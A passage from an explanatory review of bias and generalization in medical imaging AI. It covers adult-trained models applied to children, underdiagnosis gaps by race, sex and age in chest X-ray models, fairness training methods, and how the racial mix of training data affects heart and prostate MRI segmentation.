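On this evidence, adult-trained models can outline the lungs in children from about age two if the adult data come from several hospitals. Software that looks for lung disease on X-rays can be useful from about the age of two or three, but doctors should expect many false alarms until about seven. Adult-trained models judge heart size poorly in young children. The false positive rate fell gradually with age, so there is no clear age at which an adult model becomes safe to use. The evidence on thyroid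 nodules in teenagers is mixed, since a second model was as sensitive as in adults but raised more false alarms. None of the X-ray studies supports using an unmodified adult model on children under two.

### Retraining on children alone

Developers can make an adult-trained model more accurate on children by continuing its training on children's images, but this can make it less accurate on adults, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The new training changes the same internal numbers that store what the model learned from adults. If all the new images are of children, nothing in the training penalises changes that reduce accuracy on adults.

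In *PSAT*, Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline organs on 937 adult CT scans, then continued training it on 236 CT scans of children. After the training on children's scans, its Dice score on adults had fallen by 13 points out of 100 for the oesophagus, by 9 for the gallbladder, and from 81 to 0 for the prostate. To illustrate the difference in anatomy, they show a two-year-old's prostate of 3 cubic centimetres beside an adult prostate with ten times the volume.

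Including adult scans in the second stage of training avoided most of this damage. A model trained on both groups from the start also did well, scoring 80 for adult prostates and 57 for children's, compared with 81 and 13 for the model trained only on adults. Kirscher and colleagues also improved results for children without using any children's scans, by randomly shrinking the adult scans during training so that organs lost up to half their volume. This raised the score for children's bladders from 66 to 80 and did not worsen the results for adults.

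Retraining a model on children sometimes reduces its accuracy in adults only slightly. Laborie and colleagues describe a model that outlines regions of the brain on MRI. Retraining it on children alone raised its Dice score from 0.82 to 0.90 in children and lowered it only from 0.715 to 0.698 in adults. Models trained on children from the start can also be less accurate on adults. The networks in *PLUTO* learned to locate the lungs on children's side-view X-rays, and the best of them scored 0.88 on children but 0.81 and 0.79 on two small sets of adults. A hospital that uses one model for patients of all ages therefore needs to test it on adults again after retraining it for children.

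## Chest X-ray models across race, sex, age and hospitals

Chest X-ray models can also do worse for some adults than for others. Most research on this uses the same few public collections of X-rays, mainly MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. In both, software produced almost all the labels by searching radiologists' reports. The label "no finding" means that the software found no disease in the report.

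### Ill patients whom models call healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on the Boston data, the Stanford data, data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and all three combined (707,626 images). They measured each network's underdiagnosis rate, which is how often it predicted "no finding" for a patient who had a disease (the false positive rate for the "no finding" label). If a hospital used such a network to decide which patients a doctor should see first, underdiagnosed patients would wait longest.

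In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The networks were also less likely to report disease in healthy patients from these groups. The researchers concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, because a network that just read their X-rays badly would make more errors of both kinds. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. However, the test set contained only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its doctors are studying.

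These results became more worrying when *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that trained networks could predict patients' self-reported race from an X-ray alone, which radiologists normally cannot do. For identifying Black patients from chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 in the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 in the others. The final version of the study was published as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

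The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.55, and the diseases on record with 0.57 to 0.61. When the researchers removed information about bone density from the images, the networks still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. The researchers also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features, the numbers it calculates from each image. This network reached an AUROC of 0.86. A network might therefore use race in its diagnoses without any radiologist noticing.

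The result varies by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, even in new hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well to new hospitals. The networks seemed to predict race from other traits that differ between racial groups.

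### Other explanations for the gap

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the 2021 experiment could not show whether the networks were biased. They objected, among other things, to using a single threshold for patients who differ in age and health. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40.

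The formula that links the false positive rate to prevalence shows how much this difference could matter. If a network's "no finding" predictions are right equally often in both age groups, and it recognises the same share of healthy patients in each, its false positive rate would be 2.7 times as high among the younger women. This is because the rate is then proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of patients with no disease, and 0.21/0.79 is 2.7 times 0.09/0.91. The same mechanism reduces the opposite error, in which healthy patients are flagged as diseased. A network that ranks patients equally well in two groups can therefore produce the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted as selective underdiagnosis.

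Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, so the test could hide a real bias or create a false one. The software that produced the labels adds further errors. When researchers compared it with radiologists on some of the Stanford images, it had an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect).

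When a network misclassifies an ill patient as healthy, the patient faces the same delay whatever caused the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for differences in age or prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. If the labels are wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also criticised the study. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, the original researchers accepted several points in their reply, including those on prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software. They maintained that the datasets contain biases which developers must address before doctors use such models.

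Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, had already tested how much of the gap came from the mix of patients. They set each network's threshold so that its overall false positive rate was 20%. For "no finding", the rate among Black patients was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. They then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The false positive rates for "no finding" moved close to 20% in every group, and the gap at Stanford seemed to disappear.

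The networks still detected pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, less often in Black patients. At Stanford, the AUROC for Black patients was also lower, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem. Patient mix therefore explains much of the 2021 result but not every gap.

Glocker and colleagues also questioned the method of training a new final layer to predict race. They applied it to a network trained only on ordinary photographs. The AUROC for race was 0.77 to 0.79, almost the same as the 0.78 to 0.80 for a network trained to detect disease. Race is easy to predict from many kinds of image features, so predicting it from a network's features does not show that the network uses race to make a diagnosis.

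### 3,456 models from one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* by comparing 3,456 networks trained on the Boston data, which contained 357,167 images after exclusions. They trained one network for each combination of four tasks, four demographic traits, six training methods, 12 sets of technical settings and three random starting points. The tasks were to identify an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a pneumothorax or "no finding". The traits were age, sex, race, and sex and race together.

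For each network, they measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the network missed. This is the gap in false negative rates for the three diseases and in false positive rates for "no finding". They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. With ordinary training, the networks had gaps on every task. The largest were between age groups and reached 30 percentage points.

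The researchers then measured how much demographic information each network held by training a new final layer on its frozen features to predict each trait. Networks whose features predicted a trait more accurately also tended to have larger gaps for that trait. The table shows the reported correlations.

| Task | Trait | Correlation between demographic information and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
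| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

This is better evidence of a shortcut than the discovery that one network's features reveal race, because it links the amount of demographic information to the size of the errors. A network using such a shortcut would give a young patient a lower chance of disease for looking young, whatever else is on the X-ray. But the evidence is still a correlation, and some technical settings could increase both the demographic information and the gap without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues note that a network can hold demographic information without using it. Their Boston labels came from radiologists' reports, so the objection about labels applies to this study too.

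A model's use of a demographic trait isn't always a mistake. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases developers should match the model's reliance on the trait to the trait's real effect on the disease, rather than remove that reliance completely.

### Closing the gaps during training

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two of these change how much each group counts:

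- **Resampling** balances the training images so that each group appears equally often.
- **GroupDRO** tracks the network's error in each group during training and gives the most weight to the group with the largest error.

Two other methods try to remove demographic information from the network's features by adversarial training. A second final layer is trained to predict the patient's group from the features, while the rest of the network is trained to detect disease and make those predictions fail. If training succeeds, the features still contain what the network needs to detect disease but reveal little about the patient's group. The basic version, DANN, does this for all patients together. A variant, CDANN, does it separately for patients with and without the disease, so the network isn't trained to remove real differences between groups in how common the disease is. The fifth method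 averages the network's learned weights over the course of training, a general technique for making networks more reliable on new data.

Several of these methods worked well on other patients from the Boston hospital. Networks trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap while keeping overall AUROC similar. Resampling reduced the gaps in only some cases.

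However, for "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between demographic groups in calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted risks and actual rates. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. This is the conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Young adults are more likely than old ones to have a clear X-ray. If a network doesn't use age, it predicts the same chance of being healthy for a young and an old patient with similar images, which will tend to be too low for the young patient and too high for the old one.

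The fairer networks also had a lower F1 score and average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, for both "no finding" and fluid around the lungs. A hospital might accept this if it uses the network only to sort X-rays into urgent and routine, but it would be a more serious problem if doctors read the predicted risk as a probability.

Developers could also set a separate threshold for each group without changing the network, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with this. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately, the number of thresholds multiplies with each trait added, and people's reported race can change. Separate thresholds can make both error rates equal across groups only where the groups' curves of sensitivity against false-positive rate cross. To make them equal anywhere else, developers would have to deliberately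 make the network worse for one group.

### What happens at another hospital

Yang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on five other collections of X-rays: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi in Vietnam. For most comparisons they merged the five into a single outside test set.

In all 16 combinations of task and trait, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness at other hospitals. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap outside was 0.98, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have worked well for the other hospitals too. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, which means the network with the smallest gap in Boston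 would tend to have a larger gap elsewhere.

The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. In half the combinations, then, a small gap in Boston was a poor predictor of a small gap elsewhere or tended to go with a larger one. Stanford's is the only outside collection that records race, so the results for race compare two American hospitals and don't show what would happen in other countries.

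### Breaking down a gap

The researchers also trained networks at Stanford and tested them in Boston. One network predicted "no finding", and at Stanford its false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, and the network wrongly called ill women healthy more often than ill men.

To find out where such a gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the gap that existed before the move and the change in each group:

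gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change for women) − (change for men)

The false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. Out of every 1,000 ill patients of each sex, the network wrongly called 39 more women healthy in Boston than at Stanford, but only 8 more men. Almost all of the new gap therefore came from the larger increase for women. (The published figures add up to 3.0 points, not 3.2. They would match if the gap at Stanford had been 0.1 points to women's disadvantage, so the minus sign may be a matter of convention.)

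The formula applies to any measure that is an average over patients, such as sensitivity or specificity, but it can't be used in this way for AUROC, which depends on pairs of patients. Developers can use it to decide which part of the problem to work on. If most of the gap existed before the move, methods for correcting it during training may help. If most of it appeared with the move, as here, developers need to find out why the new hospital's X-rays are harder for one group. Across the tasks and traits that the researchers examined, the unequal effect of the move was an important part of the gap.

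The formula doesn't show why women were affected more. The two hospitals' collections differ in many ways, any of which might affect the sexes unequally. For example, about 10% of the Stanford images had the label "no finding", compared with 40% in Boston, and 86% were taken from the front or back, compared with 65% in Boston. The study did not test these differences separately.

### Choosing a model for hospitals it has not seen

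Developers often have images from only one hospital when they choose which version of a network to release. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for making that choice. They discarded any network whose overall AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best network with ordinary training. They then applied each rule to the remaining networks, using only the Boston data, and measured the chosen network's gap in each outside collection. For comparison, they found the network with the smallest gap there, which a developer could identify only by testing every network on the new patients. They repeated this for 42 combinations of collection, task and trait.

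On average, gaps outside Boston were smaller when the researchers chose the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group than when they chose the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes demographic information directly, gave the smallest average gap outside Boston.

The published P values make the size of the benefit look more certain than it is. Some are below 10⁻⁹⁰, but they compare 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, so they largely reflect the number of resamples. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes adversarial training as slightly better than methods such as GroupDRO on new patients. The rule also considers only gaps in error rates, so it could select a network that is poorly calibrated for some groups.

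The rule is most useful to a developer who cannot get images from the hospitals that will use the network, but it does not replace testing there. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, told Trafton that hospitals should evaluate any outside model on their own patients, and train models on their own data when they have enough.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from foundation models, such as RAD-DINO, which researchers tested on children's X-rays. Some foundation models are vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and need no disease labels. To check for pneumonia, the user gives the model an X-ray and two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence matches the image more closely. In theory, such a model might reproduce fewer labelling errors, although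 the reports it learned from contain the same doctors' judgements.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on the Boston images and reports. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it was about as accurate as three radiologists or more accurate, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But its performance differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially for combinations of sex and race. The reference standard was also based on radiologists' judgement, so any bias that radiologists share would not have counted against them.

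The researchers examined 48 findings for which the model's AUROC was at least 0.7 on 39,053 X-rays from Spain. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme figures are unreliable. For a breathing tube in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, meaning the model found every case in one group and none in the other. There were only 163 cases, so at least one group was probably very small.

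Yang, Liu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with an ordinary network trained on disease labels. In Boston, CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.85 for "no finding" and the ordinary network had 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston test images, but the ordinary network generally had smaller gaps on the collections from elsewhere. As in the 2024 study, the fairer model at one hospital was often not the fairer one at others. Adding the patient's sex, race or age to the sentences given to CheXzero reduced the gaps for "no finding" and for cloudy areas in the lungs, but not for pneumonia.

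Other pretrained models show similar gaps. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (*Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*) used 243,331 Boston X-rays to compare an ordinary network with classifiers built on two chest X-ray foundation models. They trained each one twice, once with labels from the usual rule-based software and once with labels a large language model extracted from the same reports. The table shows how much higher the false positive rate for "no finding" was among Black patients than among White patients, in percentage points.

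| Model | Gap with rule-based labels | Gap with language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| RAD-DINO | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Google's CXR Foundation | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Changing the labels reduced the gap for every model, while changing the model made little difference. The gaps between age groups shrank more, by 35% to 46%, but none of the gaps closed completely. The reductions support Bernhardt and colleagues' point that faulty labels can produce part of a gap. More accurate labels can improve the model's training or make the test fairer, and better training helps patients more.

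Results for race and sex vary between studies, but gaps by age appear in nearly all of them. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on 8,950 chest X-rays from Boston and found clear gaps between age groups and smaller ones by sex and race. Results for Asian patients varied widely, but few of them had any given disease.

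Sourget and colleagues also tested the models for a shortcut unrelated to demographics. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. A model can therefore score well by recognising drains, which doesn't help the undiagnosed patients who most need an alert. Five of the six models were better at detecting pneumothorax when the patients with the condition had drains. The sixth was close to guessing on most tasks. All six were also badly calibrated. Three gave every image a probability of about 50%, including two that ranked patients fairly well.

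In November 2026, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 small classifiers on the frozen features of three foundation models. They then erased the demographic information that a weighted sum of the features could reveal, which reduced the age gaps in underdiagnosis. This is stronger evidence that demographic information contributes to the gaps than a correlation across different networks, because the researchers changed the amount of information themselves. Erasing the information did not make it harder to work out whether a particular patient had been in the training data, so a developer who removes it for fairness still has to protect patients' privacy separately.

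### Finding shortcuts in the data

The studies above look for shortcuts after training a model, while other researchers examine the dataset first. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced a method that scores each recorded attribute, such as age, sex or scanner type, on detectability and utility. Detectability is how easily a model can recognise the attribute from the image, and utility is how much knowing the attribute reveals about the label. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model can recognise it and use it to predict the label. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT and plotted every attribute on a chart of the two scores.

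The two scores may explain why chest X-ray models have larger gaps by age than by race. Networks can recognise race very accurately, but race was only weakly related to the recorded diseases in the *Reading Race* experiments. Age is also easy to recognise, and it is strongly related to whether an X-ray shows disease, so using it can improve a model's predictions more than using race.

Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT and tested it on one set of medical images and one set of texts from health records, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. In the images, the attributes with the highest risk were the image's height and width and the year of collection. In the texts, the doctor's specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. A fairness check limited to demographic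 groups would not look for these attributes. However, G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes, and a high score shows that a shortcut is available, not that a particular model uses it.

Researchers can check a finished model by changing one thing in an image and seeing whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that makes artificial changes to chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts in the models that interpret them.

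## Heart scans and the racial mix of the training data

A team at King's College London used MRI scans of the heart to test directly how the racial mix of the training data affects the gap in a network's accuracy between racial groups. They trained the same network several times and changed only the proportions of Black, Asian and White people in the training data. Most researchers who study chest X-ray networks work with whatever patients a hospital had, so they can measure a gap between racial groups but can't easily tell how much of it comes from the mix of patients.

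### Outlining the heart and scoring the outline

A heart MRI shows a stack of slices through the chest at many moments of the heartbeat. To measure how well the heart pumps, a cardiologist outlines the blood in each ventricle (the two main pumping chambers) and the muscle around the left one, once when the heart is fullest and once when it is emptiest. Adding up the areas across the slices gives the volumes, and from those the share of blood that leaves the ventricle at each beat:

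ejection fraction = (fullest volume − emptiest volume) / fullest volume

Doctors classify heart failure by this figure. According to King's Health Partners (2026), outlining the heart by hand used to take about 20 minutes per patient, and a neural network does the outlining in seconds.

Researchers compare the network's outline with an expert's using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area inside the expert's outline + area inside the network's outline)

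If each outline encloses 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the Dice score is 0.90. The same error lowers the score more in a small structure. If the expert draws a circle with a radius of 20 pixels and the network draws one of 19 around the same centre, the score is 0.95, but with radii of 10 and 9 it is about 0.90. A network could therefore be equally precise in two groups and still score lower in the one with smaller hearts. The score also doesn't distinguish an outline that is too small from one that is the right size but slightly misplaced, which still gives the right volume.

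### The gap in UK Biobank

Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trained nnU-Net, a widely used network for outlining structures in medical images, on heart scans from 4,410 UK Biobank participants. Of these, 81% were White and 4% were Black, and none had known heart disease. On scans from 1,250 other participants, the average Dice score was 0.924 for White people and 0.860 for Black people. Men and women had almost identical scores.

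Across the six ethnic groups, the more people a group had in the training data, the higher its score. Scores ranged from 0.924 for White people (3,570 in training) to 0.838 for Chinese people (87), with Asian people (313) at 0.883 and Black people (190) at 0.860.

The researchers adjusted for sex, body size, blood pressure, heart size, diabetes, high cholesterol, smoking and the centre where experts drew the outlines. The gap remained, at 0.93 for White people and 0.85 for Black people, so neither smaller hearts nor the measured heart-risk factors explain it.

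The effect on clinical measurements was less consistent. The average error in the left ventricle's ejection fraction was 2.1 percentage points for White people and 3.3 for Black people, but the error in heart muscle mass was smaller for Black people. The researchers also trained a version that included patients with heart muscle disease and used its ejection fractions to sort 150 such patients into categories of heart failure. Depending on the category, the error rate was 4% to 7% for White patients and 9% to 23% for the rest, a group of only 43 people, eight of them Black.

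### Changing the mix

For *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022), Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues trained nnU-Net on five mixes of Black and White participants, with 176 people in each. They tested each version on 84 other people, half Black and half White, then repeated the experiment with Asian and White participants. The table gives the median Dice scores for four of the mixes. The fifth, with 75% Black or Asian participants, had the highest overall score in both experiments.

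| Black or Asian share of training data | Black people | White people | Asian people | White people (Asian experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

Most of the gain came from the first quarter. Replacing 44 White people with 44 Black people raised the score for Black people by 0.032 without lowering the score for White people. Halving the number of White people in training lowered their score by only 0.001. Each group seems to need a modest number of its own scans, and adding more beyond that helps little.

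When the training data had a 50:50 mix, Dice scores were higher for Black and Asian people than for White people. The scores were level when Black or Asian people made up about 25% of the data. The researchers suggest that White participants' hearts may vary more and so be harder to outline. Errors in volumes and ejection fraction showed no clear trend across the mixes, so a gap of 0.03 in Dice may make little difference to the measurements a cardiologist takes from the scan.

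The design of the network matters too. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) ran the Black and White experiment on four designs and matched participants by age. The table shows the White score minus the Black score, so a negative figure means Black people scored higher.

| Black share of training data | nnU-Net | U-Net | Swin-Unet | DeepLabv3+ |
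|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.18 | 0.044 |
| 25% | −0.018 | 0.022 | −0.014 | −0.001 |
| 50% | −0.033 | −0.019 | −0.021 | −0.008 |
| 75% | −0.043 | 0.008 | −0.036 | −0.011 |
| 100% | −0.074 | −0.008 | −0.048 | −0.027 |

All four networks did worse on Black people when their training data included none, but the gap was nearly six times as large for Swin-Unet as for nnU-Net. When Black people made up 25% of the training data, most or all of the gap disappeared in every network. The U-Net column is erratic because U-Net's scores for White people varied by about 0.05 between training mixes, so its smaller gaps mean little.

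### The cause lies mostly outside the heart

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, looked for differences between the heart scans of Black and White people. They trained a network to identify race using 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched by age and sex and all scanned at one centre. The network was right 95.9% of the time when given the images and 74.2% of the time when given only the experts' outlines, where guessing would give 50%. Networks can also identify race from chest X-rays. The hearts therefore differ somewhat in shape, but most of the difference is in the rest of the image.

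Heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the network were consistent with this. The strongest area was on the heart in only 6% of test images. It was elsewhere in the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and on artefacts, which are distortions introduced by scanning, in 50%. Accuracy fell to 55.4% when the researchers cropped the images to a box around the heart, but was still 91.3% when they kept the whole image and blurred the heart.

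Race could also be predicted from the internal features of the outlining networks with about 95% accuracy, whatever racial mix they were trained on. As with X-rays, this doesn't prove that the networks' outlines depend on race. Retraining the networks on cropped images gives better evidence. This narrowed the gap between Black and White people, but the gap remained statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the remaining gap comes from the anatomy of the heart and from the tissue still visible around smaller hearts, because every crop had to be big enough for the largest heart.

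The researchers' preferred explanation is body composition. An outlining network uses the whole slice as context, so if nearly all the bodies in its training data carry fat in a similar pattern, it may outline the heart less accurately in a body with a different pattern. Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 against 26.9), but the gap persisted when the team also matched people on body mass index, so the amount of fat is not enough to explain it. Body mass index doesn't measure where fat is, so fat distribution could still matter.

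Scan quality is harder to separate from body composition, because one common artefact, ghosting, repeats skin and fat as faint copies across the image. Poorer or older equipment is unlikely to explain the gap, since everyone had the same type of scanner. The year of the scan predicted the Dice score among Black participants, and by chance the White participants had been scanned earlier. But the gap did not change when participants were also matched by scan year.

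### Repeating the scans of 15 people

If the problem is that the training data contains few scans of some groups, training the network on those scans more often might help. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, using a deliberately extreme training set of 4,221 White people and 15 Black people.

| Training method | White people | Black people |
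|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Reweighing | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| GroupDRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |

Oversampling, which repeats the 15 Black people's scans until they make up half of each training batch, closed the gap almost completely. Reweighing, which makes errors on those scans count more but doesn't show them to the network more often, made the results worse. Oversampling worked with only 15 people, which suggests that Black people's share of each training batch matters more than how many Black people are in the training set. This fits the earlier UK Biobank result, where a training set with 190 Black people out of 4,410 had left a wide gap.

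The team used one network to find the heart and a second to outline it in the cropped image. Cropping raised the scores to 0.959 for White people and 0.937 for Black people, and adding oversampling changed these only slightly. A remedy that works for one group still needs to be tested in others. In a parallel experiment with Asian people, oversampling alone closed the gap, but combining it with cropping widened the gap to 0.063, nearly three times the gap with cropping alone.

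The researchers then tested the networks on 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London, 54 of them Black. Even the ordinary network showed no significant gap between White patients (0.886) and Black patients (0.879), and oversampling slightly lowered both scores. The test may have been easier because it used only images of the heart at its fullest. Cropping with oversampling scored best among the methods a hospital could use, at 0.928 for White patients and 0.920 for Black patients.

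### The prostate experiment

Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation*, applied the same design to MRI scans of the prostate, which doctors outline when planning radiotherapy. They used 32 pairs of Black and White patients, matched by age and prostate volume. They trained each network on 24 patients, in the same five racial mixes, and rotated the training and test groups so that all 64 patients served as test cases.

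Only the network trained on White patients alone showed a significant difference, a Dice gap of 0.02 in favour of White patients (*p* = 0.03). With five comparisons, a common correction for chance findings requires *p* below 0.01, so this difference is not significant after correction. When all five mixes were analysed together, the gap narrowed by about 0.006 for every 25 extra percentage points of Black patients in training (*p* = 0.041).

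The experiment had too little data to settle the question, but its results suggest a small effect rather than none. The estimated shift from an all-White to an all-Black training set is 0.024, and the *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.047. That interval is probably too narrow, because the same 64 patients appear in all five comparisons. The equivalent shift in the 2022 heart experiment was 0.071, so the racial mix probably matters less for prostates, at least in patients matched for prostate size.

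The team also trained a network on 385 scans from five public collections that don't record race. It scored 0.87 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients, and the difference was not significant. The scans came from several hospitals and makes of scanner, and that variety may have helped.

### When balance helps and when size matters more

Balancing a training set can mean discarding data. Puyol-Antón and colleagues report that an earlier network of theirs, trained on a much smaller, racially balanced set, had a much smaller racial gap but worse accuracy overall. Oversampling avoids this problem because it keeps every scan.

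Whether balancing the training data is worthwhile depends on the task. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) held the size of the training set fixed and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%, using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The share made no difference for some groups and a large difference for others. A network trained to detect fluid around the lungs was equally accurate on older patients whether this stage of training included only older patients or none, but leaving out one source of skin images lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10%.

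The usual rules of thumb did not predict which groups would benefit. It didn't matter consistently whether a group was rare in the earlier training data, whether the network did badly on it, or whether its disease rate was unusual. The better predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the network's internal features when patients had the same diagnosis. If that distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε, and developers retrain only the final layer, then

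change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε at 0.02, no change in the training mix could move a group's accuracy by more than four points beyond the overall change. In two chest X-ray foundation models, the features differed most by the angle of the X-ray and the procedure used. Balancing the training data by those two traits raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues advise developers to first measure how much the features differ by each trait, balance the data by the traits with large differences, and otherwise spend their budget on more and better data.

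The heart results fit this account, since race was prominent in the features of the networks that outline the heart, and the racial mix of the training data made a large difference. But balancing the data by race did little for chest X-rays, even though networks can detect race in those too. For the mix to matter, the racial groups probably also have to look different in ways that affect the task.

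### Adding data from another hospital

The heart scans in UK Biobank all followed one protocol, so varying the racial mix of the training data changed little else. Developers who need more data from a small group usually have to get it from another hospital, where equipment, practices and disease rates also differ.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. They trained a network on one hospital's images, then added a second hospital's, and tested both versions on patients from the two hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each version by its accuracy in its worst group. The extra data lowered this score in 43% of the 108 combinations of hospitals and label, even though the test included patients from the hospital that had supplied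 it. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

The likely cause is that the network recognises the hospital from the image and uses it to guess the diagnosis. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the Boston images but 1.3% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Guessing this way makes the network less accurate for ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rarer and for healthy patients at the other. In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whom this guess would label correctly and fell for the rest. Adding data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but often hurt with pneumonia. Discarding images until the disease rates matched often, but not always, helped.

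Models built on patient records have the same problem. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, built models on 1,000 patients from each of 12 American hospitals with intensive-care units, then added 1,000 from another hospital in the group. For Black patients, the best choice of hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Adding data with a larger share or number of Black patients did not reliably help, and neither did choosing the hospital whose patients most resembled the target hospital's.

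Some of this is noise. Each test set had 400 patients, so at one hospital where 1.5% of patients were Black, it included about six Black patients. Small samples probably also explain why *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) found that adding three hospitals' data cut the accuracy gap between groups from 0.329 to 0.050 at one hospital but widened it from 0.198 to 0.448 at another. Adding data can also make results worse in larger collections, though by less. In *Representation Matters* (2021), a skin-image model had an AUROC of 0.890 when trained on all 16,965 images and 0.905 when trained without the 7,401 that came from one large study.

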